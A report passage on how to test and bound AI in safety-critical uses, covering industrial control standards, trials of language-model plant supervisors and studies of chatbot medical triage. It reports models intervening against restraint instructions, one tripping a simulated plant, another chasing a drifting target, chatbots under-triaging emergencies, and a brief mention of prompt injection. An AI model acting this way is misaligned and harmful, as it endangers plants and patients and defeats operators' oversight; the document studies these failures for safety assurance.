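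Faster testing helps most when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the one-in-a-billion target takes 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second gains nothing, because it already runs at that speed. Credit scoring and triage are closer to the once-a-day system, since each person needs only one decision and a computer can work through stored cases overnight. But Littlewood and Strigini observe in their 2011 paper that when simulation makes many trials practical, the doubt shifts from the number of trials to the test equipment and the "oracle", which marks each answer right or wrong.

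### Learning from operation

Once a system is in service, every use is a potential trial if somebody counts the uses. Pan and colleagues call this count the exposure and measure it in miles, hours of work or tool calls. Their data on disengagements, in which a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, show why exposure matters. The data cover California from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
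|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest disengagement rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its rate was seven times as high. Even the rates are an imperfect measure of safety, since a disengagement can happen without a crash, and a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over.

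For the same reason, Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from collections of AI incident reports. Forty reports of agents deleting a database could come from 10,000 tasks or 10 billion. The reports are still useful for learning how such failures happen, and a single one can disprove a claim that the failure is impossible.

The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. If the log shows four failures in 50,000 decisions but not whether they were false alarms or missed dangers, an assessor might try to allow for the missing detail cautiously. They show that such attempts can still produce dangerously optimistic claims. Some of the detail is hard to recover. When the monitor brakes and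 there is no crash, someone has to reconstruct whether the car would have crashed without braking.

Salako and Muhammad also describe staged deployment, in which a small fleet runs first and its safe operation justifies a larger one. This limits the total harm while there is little evidence that the system is safe, but the first people exposed still face the risk, with less assurance than later users will have.

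### Asking less of the AI

The most promising approach is to design the system so that nobody has to claim the model fails only once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to use separate, redundant protection to achieve it.

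Testing a learned controller and its shutdown system separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that the controller makes a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 runs, and another 3,000 show that a simple shutdown system fails to stop such an error less than once in 1,000 times. Multiplying the two limits gives a rate of unstopped errors below one in a million, with at least 90% confidence, after 6,000 trials instead of three million. (IEC 61508, the standard for such shutdown systems, grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail.) However, the second set of trials has to use the kinds of error that the controller really makes. If a faulty temperature sensor misleads both the controller and the shutdown system, they fail together and multiplying the limits gives the wrong rate.

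This approach works best where engineers can state the danger as a simple limit, such as a maximum pressure or the £100 cap on the shop's refund agent. It helps less in triage, because no simple device can detect every emergency that a model misses.

The owner of a film recommender can skip this testing and instead give a new version to a small share of viewers, collect three million trials in a few days, and withdraw the version if people dislike it. A hospital can't do the same with a triage tool. The rule of three calls for 3/p trials, and in that many trials a system that fails at exactly the rate p will fail three times on average, however small p is. Three failures of the recommender would leave three viewers with a dull film, but in a live trial of a triage tool with nobody checking its ratings, they would send three patients with emergencies back to the waiting room.

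## Industrial control: keeping a learned controller within safe limits

Industrial plants usually have one set of equipment to run a process and another to stop it if it becomes dangerous. The amount of evidence needed for a learned model depends on whether it helps run the process or has to stop it, and on how well the rest of the plant can contain its mistakes.

A boiler shows how ordinary control works. A sensor measures the steam pressure. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, which is the pressure the operator wants, and calculates a correction. An actuator, here a motor on the fuel valve, makes the correction, and the process (the fire, water and steam) responds. The sensor then measures the new pressure and the loop repeats. Most controllers use some version of the PID formula, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

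correction = K₁ × error + K₂ × (error added up over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of the error)

The error is the setpoint minus the reading, and an engineer chooses the three constants. If the pressure stays slightly low for an hour, the second term grows until the valve opens far enough. An engineer can read the whole formula and work out its response to any reading, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

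Big plants add a slower supervisory layer, which changes the setpoints every few minutes. It often uses model predictive control, in which software uses equations describing the plant to forecast the effects of several possible moves, then picks the best. Recent work on language models for industrial control mostly targets this layer, because a model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow to run a fuel valve. The control loops below this layer smooth out small disturbances, but they will also drive the plant steadily towards a bad setpoint if they are given one.

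### Where plants use AI

Engineers commonly sort a plant's equipment and computers into the levels of the Purdue model, with sensors and valves at the bottom and office systems at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

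| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models and to spot unusual readings |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
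| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the archive of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant and office data together |

Plants mainly use predictive models at levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible readings. They cite no error rates for this judgement, and the guidance is voluntary.

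The guidance allows AI in control, but advises owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. It advises those who do use AI to limit its active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also advises them to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation.

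Even a model that only advises a maintenance crew can lead to expensive mistakes. CISA gives a hypothetical example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists is that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure could cost far more, especially if the crew has stopped routine inspections because it has the model.

### How learned models go wrong on a plant

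Changes to a plant are a common cause of distribution shift. If the owner fits a larger pump, a model that learned the old pump's vibration may report a false fault or miss a real one. CISA calls the gradual loss of accuracy "model drift". The owner can check for drift by logging the model's inputs and outputs and comparing them with known safe ranges.

Sensors fail too. A loose temperature probe measures the air outside the vessel, and the controller adds heat to a reactor that is already hot. A PID controller would do the same, but an engineer can predict this from the formula. A learned model with fifty inputs may respond unexpectedly to a combination of readings that never occurred in its training data. Those data also contain few dangerous events, because plants run normally nearly all the time. CISA lists safety-related edge cases among the data that are hard to capture.

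A detector with a low error rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a model checks a healthy compressor once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm on one check in 1,000. That makes about 526 false alarms a year. If the model also detects one real fault a year, only about one alarm in 527 is real. CISA warns that such errors distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and asks owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

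Operators who rarely run the plant by hand get worse at it. If a model works well for two years, they may then have to take over in the middle of an upset, which is when manual control is hardest. CISA recommends that they keep practising and learn to check a model's output against something else, such as a separate sensor or the sound of the machine. (Operators can also defer too readily to a model that is still working.)

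An attacker can tamper with a model's training data or live inputs, and a language model may follow instructions hidden in a document. Connecting a model to the plant can also give an intruder a new way in. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back. This suits a model that only gives advice, but one that changes setpoints needs a way into the plant's network, so its owner cannot isolate it as completely.

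### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the ordinary controller does. On the boiler, it might include a pressure sensor, a small dedicated computer and a second fuel valve that closes when the pressure reaches 30 bar. Engineers call this shutdown a trip, and they call each event that requires one a demand.

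Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describes IEC 61508 as a basic standard for all industries that covers hardware and software and treats failure in terms of probability. Each of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs) sets a range for how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

| Level | Chance of failure per demand, if there is at most one demand a year | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, if demands are more frequent or continuous |
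|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers can calculate which safety integrity level (SIL) a system meets when its hardware fails through wear. Suppose a shutoff valve jams once in 50 years on average, and the crew only discovers a jam when it tests the valve each year. Each jam then lasts six months on average, so the valve is stuck for 0.02 jams per year × 0.5 years = 1% of the time. It fails 1 in 100 times it is needed, which is just within SIL 1. Testing it every six months would halve the failure rate.

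The accident rate also depends on how often the plant needs the valve:

accidents per year = demands per year × chance of failure per demand

If the controller drives the boiler to its limit once a year, the result is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century. Suppose the owner installs a learned controller that saves fuel by running closer to the limit, and it reaches the limit ten times a year. If the safety system has a separate 1% chance of failing on each demand, the rate rises to 0.1 accidents a year, or one a decade, even though the safety system hasn't changed. To get back to one a century, the owner needs a safety system that fails on only 1 demand in 1,000. A better controller that reaches the limit once in ten years would instead cut the rate to 0.001 accidents a year with the original safety system.

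The multiplication overstates the danger when failures are jams that last until somebody finds them. The valve jams 0.02 times a year, and each jam can cause at most one accident before the crew repairs it, so even daily demands would cause no more than about 0.02 accidents a year. At high demand rates, how often the valve breaks therefore matters more than the chance that it is already broken, which is why the standard switches to failures per hour. A rate of 0.02 failures a year is about 2.3 per million hours, which is again SIL 1.

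Sharing a sensor is worse. Suppose the plant is back to one demand a year, but the controller and the safety system read the same pressure sensor, and one demand in ten occurs because that sensor reads too low. The controller then adds fuel, while the safety system gets the same low reading and does nothing. The accident rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 a year

or about eleven times the original. Making the valve and computer ten times as reliable only reduces it to 0.101. A learned controller that takes readings from all over the plant makes this kind of overlap easy to create by accident, so the owner needs to trace every input back to its sensor.

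### A learned model as the safety function

A learned model may be the only practical way to detect some hazards. For example, a camera with an image-recognition model might detect a worker's hand inside a press, which no pressure switch can do. The main international guidance on such uses is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged.

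TR 5469 explains that engineers have many methods for avoiding mistakes in conventional safety software. These methods depend on a specification of what the software must do, which reviewers use to check the code. A learned model gets its behaviour from data instead. Nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that means "hand", so reviewers have no complete specification to check against. Training also favours common cases and may steer the model away from rare but critical conditions.

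The calculation for the jammed valve doesn't apply to a learned model either. Valves jam at random, so a second valve in the same pipe will usually still work, but a model that misses a gloved hand may miss it every time, and a second copy of the model would miss it too. That leaves measuring the failure rate by testing. Even the weakest end of SIL 3 would require at least about 3,000 realistic, independent demands without a failure. TR 5469 warns that if the model goes on learning after approval, its behaviour moves away from what the testers examined.

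TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can build and review entirely under existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify extra methods for the rest. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models probably belong in Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them may be Class I.

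The report combines these classes with levels of use:

- Level A is AI inside the safety system, either making its decisions (A1) or doing something else there, such as diagnostics (A2).
- Level B is AI that developers use only while building the safety system.
- Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant makes demands on it.
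- Level D is AI that cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have isolated it sufficiently.

The report offers no suitable set of methods for Class III technology at levels A to C. It allows any class at level D, even a model that keeps learning. The boiler's learned controller would be level C because it raised the demand rate from one to ten a year. Putting the shutdown system on its own computer is therefore not enough to reach level D.

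TR 5469 gives an example classification but no requirements that an assessor could certify against. Its successor, the three-part technical specification TS 22440, should fill part of that gap. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German notice of the project, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions around an AI system, and for AI used to develop safety functions. Owners are to use it alongside existing safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

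### Simple controllers and checks on proposed actions

A plant can use a complex controller without relying on it for safety. In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, the complex controller normally runs the process while a simple, thoroughly analysed one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the process reaches a state that controller couldn't recover it from.

The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. Suppose the boiler trips at 3,000 kPa, its pressure can rise by at most 10 kPa a second, and the simple controller needs 15 seconds to stop the rise. The monitor must switch by the time the pressure reaches 3,000 − 10 × 15 = 2,850 kPa. If engineers have underestimated the rate of rise, the switch comes too late. If they allow a large margin, the plant runs under the simple controller much of the time and loses the savings that justified the complex one.

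Simplex keeps the plant running under a simpler controller, whereas a safety instrumented system shuts it down. If a Simplex monitor catches nine out of ten of the learned controller's excursions, the boiler's safety system is back to one demand a year. But the safety argument now depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, so it needs evidence for all three.

Another approach is to check each action before the plant carries it out. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, argue that a language model should propose actions but never be allowed to execute them, because it can name equipment that does not exist or propose a setting outside a valve's limits. In their design, ordinary software checks each proposal. If a proposal fails the check, the software returns the reason to the model, which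 tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional fallback takes over.

Rule-based checks can quickly confirm that a valve exists, that a setpoint is within its range and that the rules allow the plant to move from its present state to the proposed one. However, a reactor temperature of 120 °C may be within the permitted range and still be unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open. To catch that, the software has to simulate the proposed change from the plant's current state, which takes longer. This check can still approve a bad move if the plant no longer behaves as the simulator's equations predict.

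Vyas and colleagues also say that the approach adds little where a table of rules already covers the faults, and that a language model is too slow where the plant must react within milliseconds.

### Trials of learned supervisors

Learned controllers were running industrial equipment before language models were. In 2018, Google let an AI system directly adjust the cooling of its data centres, though operators could take back control. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, to control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Such trials show that the technology can work, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if nothing went wrong in those 35 days, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 31 failures a year.

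In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning has not been widely adopted in process industries. It needs a lot of training experience, transfers poorly from one system to another, and depends on a carefully designed reward. Much of the appeal of language models is that they don't need such training for each plant. The three studies of language-model supervisors described below, all from 2026, took place in simulation.

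Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested whether a language model could set purity targets for a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose new targets every five minutes, and model predictive control carried them out. Rosenthal compared the 95th-percentile error of this setup with that of model predictive control alone at 16 operating points.

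The language model had a lower error than conventional control, 58.6 against 162.1, when the column had to reach new targets from an unsuitable starting point. But its error was about ten times higher, 3.90 against 0.38, when the column was already on target and only had to withstand a disturbance. The first result is weaker evidence because about 416 of the model's 800 runs on new targets failed to finish. If the error figures exclude those runs, they understate the model's error. A second language model also handled disturbances worse than conventional control, though only by a factor of about two.

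In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) tested supervisors on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant with a reactor that becomes unstable without control. The supervisors could change nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops, start one of four prepared procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. Each supervisor faced 13 situations three times, making 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours each. In five of the situations (15 episodes), the right decision was to do nothing.

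| Supervisor | Trips in 39 episodes | Needless interventions in 15 episodes | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced conventional control | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Script with nine alarm rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

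Full conventional control, with all its loops left on throughout, prevented every trip and produced the most. Reduced conventional control, the same system with some loops switched off, as they often are in real plants, tripped 15 times. The language models compare well with the reduced version, but switching those loops on was one of the actions open to them. Alhazmi points out that full conventional control had the advantage of being tuned for this particular plant.

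The needless interventions matter more than the three trips suggest. Across the four versions, the language models intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes that needed no action, even though their instructions called for restraint and they had a forecast showing that the plant would stay within its limits for the next six hours. In one of those episodes, the plant would have settled by itself, but GLM-5.2 made five changes and drained a vessel until the plant tripped, so the AI itself caused a demand on the safety system.

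The models were much better at diagnosis than the script. At high effort, Sonnet 5's final diagnosis was right in 26 of 39 episodes, compared with 3 for the script. Sonnet 5's first diagnosis was right in only 10, so an operator who acted on it immediately would usually have been misled.

How the software presents the plant's condition also affected the results. In one situation, Sonnet 5 took no action while the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off its target composition. When Alhazmi changed the status summary to show the gap between the target and actual values, instead of listing the two separately, the model corrected the fault in all three runs. The controller therefore needs to be retested when the summary is redesigned, just as it does when the model is replaced.

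### What the checks missed

Both studies used a simulator to screen proposed actions, and in both the screening missed harm that built up over several actions. Alhazmi's check ran each action forward for six hours. In the three episodes that tripped, every action the plant carried out had passed the check, but together the actions upset the liquid levels over the following 10 to 22 hours. The check missed this even though the simulator had exact information about the plant's state and the disturbance affecting it, which no real plant offers.

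In Rosenthal's column, the language model had instructions to minimise error. In six of ten runs at one operating point, it kept moving its target to match the disturbed purity. The check covered the next 30 minutes and approved the early steps because each one looked safe by itself. It blocked the later ones and held the column at the last approved target, which had already drifted. This cut the worst error from 11.46 to 0.77 but did not bring the column back to its specification. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the behaviour in all ten runs, which is encouraging, but this fix was possible only because Rosenthal had already found the fault.

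Checks can also block too much. Rosenthal's check recorded 590 blocks, of which 534 occurred because the column's target purity, 99%, was also the upper limit, so even an overshoot of less than a tenth of a percentage point counted as a violation. At one operating point, the check rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, and every run ended there because there was no earlier approved target to fall back on. Setting the target slightly inside the limit would avoid most of these blocks. The check did help in 318 of the blocks, where it replaced an off-target proposal with the correct target.

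Alhazmi proposes checks on whole sequences of actions and a stricter rule that forbids any intervention while the forecast shows the plant staying within its limits. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cautious rule of this kind cut the share of time the plant ran without handing control to an operator from 100% to 41%. An owner who hoped to save on staff may therefore save little.

Checks on actions work best when the task is narrow. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues simulated a laboratory unit that fills and mixes tanks, and had two small OpenAI models recover it from faults such as a blocked pipe. Other software had already identified the fault, and the models received a map of the equipment and its permitted states. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and the older GPT-4o-mini in 51. GPT-4o-mini never left out a necessary pump or valve, but when the main pump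 was worn, it often started that pump too, and only half of those runs succeeded.

Even a perfect score in 60 independent runs would show only that the failure rate is below about 5%. These runs repeated each fault ten times, so they are not fully independent and provide weaker evidence. Recovery took 33 to 41 seconds on average, which is fast enough for filling tanks but not for a boiler whose pressure rises by 10 kPa a second.

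### Confining the model to explanation

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant in use at two gas power plants. When a turbine trips, an engineer has to trace the cause back through thousands of linked logic blocks, which can take hours. The assistant finds the relevant blocks and explains them. It can read plant data but cannot write to the control system, and it runs on a local server because the plants do not let their data leave the site.

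Ordinary software traces the control logic using a map it builds from a file that the engineering tool exports. For one site, the map has about 221,000 points covering seven controllers. The language model helps classify the engineer's question when simple rules can't, and then puts the result into words. The system doesn't answer questions outside the eight types it supports, and if a name could refer to several blocks, it prompts the engineer to choose one.

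The developers had first tried to give AI more of the work. One version read the logic from a 6,979-page PDF, but only 51% of the connections it extracted were correct. Another let a language model plan its own searches of the map. On 40 test questions, each asked three times, that version scored 85% for correct answers and the final design scored 94%. The final design also retrieved the same evidence each time a question was repeated, while the self-planning version's evidence varied. Engineers investigating a trip need that consistency so that colleagues who ask the same question see the same blocks. The scores are weaker evidence, because software generated the questions around a single alarm and another language model marked the answers.

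Fu and Gabriel also replayed a trip from October 2025. The assistant traced the alarm to a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions. A separate tool then analysed archived readings and confirmed that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97. This is one incident with a known answer, and the developers have not measured whether the assistant makes engineers faster or prevents repeat failures.

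The assistant cannot change a setpoint, so it cannot itself drive the turbine to a limit. It could still contribute to a second trip if an engineer accepted a wrong explanation and restarted the turbine with the valve still stuck. But the engineer would have time before restarting to look at the retrieved blocks and the valve's recorded position.

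## Clinical triage: what tests of accuracy have found

Many emergency departments triage patients into five levels of urgency. Under the Manchester Triage System, common in British hospitals, a patient at the top level should see a clinician at once, while one at the bottom level can wait up to four hours. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage is the reverse. Under-triage can kill, whereas over-triage mostly wastes time and money, although treating patients with minor illnesses too soon also slows care for someone having a stroke. Given the relative harms discussed earlier, a good triage tool should be set to allow many needless referrals to avoid one missed emergency.

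AI triage tools differ in who acts on their output. Hospital scoring models run in the background on patients' records and alert staff when a patient's risk of a complication rises. Prioritisation tools reorder a queue, for example by moving a head scan with a suspected bleed to the top of a radiologist's list or suggesting an urgency level for someone who has just arrived in the emergency department. If the software misses the bleed, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later, and a low rating may also sway the staff who see it. A chatbot that advises the public lacks this safeguard, because a person who gets the wrong advice may stay at home.

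### A sepsis model at a new hospital

The best-known disappointment among hospital scoring models is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine.

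Their main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so the move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop.

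Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did roughly as well as chance when they counted only the scores it gave before doctors ordered a blood culture. Doctors order this test when they already suspect an infection, so a model can look accurate because its scores reflect what doctors have already begun to do.

Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital its own version of the model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

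### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing how urgently it told people to seek care, and they reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They collected 960 responses by putting each of the 60 cases to the chatbot in 16 variations. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, added an obstacle such as poor insurance, or added another person's opinion of the symptoms.

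The chatbot had to choose one of four triage levels for each case. Three physicians had already set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. The results below are for the half of the cases that had a single correct level.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
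| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

In all 33 missed emergencies, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It gave most of the over-triaged home-care patients advice that was one level too high, and sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses cover only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The chatbot under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses. It often mentioned the danger in its explanation and then discounted it. In one response, it described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but also reassured patients that they were "still speaking in full sentences". It under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 responses,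 all from the version of the case that included laboratory results, some of which looked reassuring.

The researchers also tested the chatbot on four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 of its responses were correct. If the main analysis had included them, the under-triage rate would have been 33 in 192, or 17%. The chatbot did well when the signs of an illness were obvious, but badly when the danger was that the illness would get worse.

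In half the variations, the patient passed on another person's opinion, which was either false reassurance, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, or a false alarm. Among cases where two adjacent levels were acceptable, shifts in the chatbot's recommendation were four times as common with a remark (32 of 240 responses) as without one (8 of 240). The odds ratio was higher, at 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), because it compares odds rather than frequencies and adjusts for differences between cases. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range. The researchers found no significant effect on under-triage in the urgent and emergency cases with one correct level, nor any significant effect of race or sex, though the study was too small to rule out a difference that would matter.

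### Missing crisis messages

ChatGPT can show a banner that links to a US suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven patients who described suicidal thoughts, again in two versions with 16 variations each. For one patient, who had a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results, which are not evidence of a lower suicide risk.

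In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* suggest they were more erratic than inverted, which is still a problem in a safeguard. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had identified a suicide method, and in 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, all the banners went to a single patient.

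The effect of the blood tests should be retested, since OpenAI has made it easier to supply them. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reported on the new feature in July. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) also found gaps in crisis advice, counting complete crisis responses in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

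### Why errors can gather at the extremes

Part of the pattern in the ChatGPT Health results comes from the scale. It has no level above emergency or below home care, so every error on an emergency is under-triage and every error on a home-care case is over-triage. A tool that defaults to a middle level in uncertain cases will look accurate in the middle and poor at both ends. At the extreme, a tool that sent everyone to a doctor within 24–48 hours would score 100% on patients at that level and miss every emergency.

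Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot favours middle urgency ratings because extreme cases are scarce in its training data, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, when the right rating is uncertain, a triage tool should choose a more urgent one rather than default to the middle.

Other chatbots do tend to rate cases as too urgent, at least in psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 written cases and a similar four-level scale. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). They did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, rating only 19.6% of them correctly. The missed emergencies often lacked a standard warning sign such as active suicidal intent, which resembles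 the asthma failure, where the patient could still speak in full sentences. The two studies used different models, different prompts and mostly different illnesses, so it is hard to say why their error patterns differ, but chatbots' errors clearly do not always concentrate at the extremes.

### Disputes over the cases and the answer format

Some of the objections to the ChatGPT Health study came before publication. An anonymous reviewer noted in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that most of the variations barely changed the answers, so the chatbot had not really faced 960 independent tests.

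Reviewers also doubted that the prompts resembled real questions. Each prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to DHInsights, the company said it designed the tool for conversations in which users add context, not for a single prompt. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued in the paper that their clean, complete cases were probably easier than what real patients would type.

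The most thorough retest is by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each case as a patient's message with the same facts, and varied whether the models had to answer with a letter. When the models answered in free text, two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted the advice into a triage level, so each of them also scored its own answers.

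| Wording and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format barely changed overall accuracy but tripled the under-triage rate. In free-text answers to patient-style messages, typical advice to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scale has no level for "today", and the models that converted answers to the scale usually scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours", which counts as a missed emergency.

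In an earlier experiment by the same group, free text looked better. On an asthma case the researchers had written themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. A single percentage from one answer format is therefore a poor guide to how safe a chatbot's advice is.

This weakens the 52% as a general figure more than it weakens the asthma finding. ChatGPT Health picked its own answer letters, so no converter could have misread its advice. The six later models also under-triaged the asthma patient in 8 of 12 responses when they saw only the symptoms, in the original wording and format. Those responses may not be mistakes, because physicians disagreed about the right answer. The three in the original study thought the patient clearly needed an emergency department, but the one who checked the retest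 did not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that changing the format may change the advice as well as how it is scored.

### Whether chatbots ask, and how later models do

OpenAI's defence relies on the chatbot asking for information the patient has left out. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that reveal a patient's information in stages. At 74 of the 269 test points, the right response was to ask for more information before recommending anything. Given only the patient's words, the models did so 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common error was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away.

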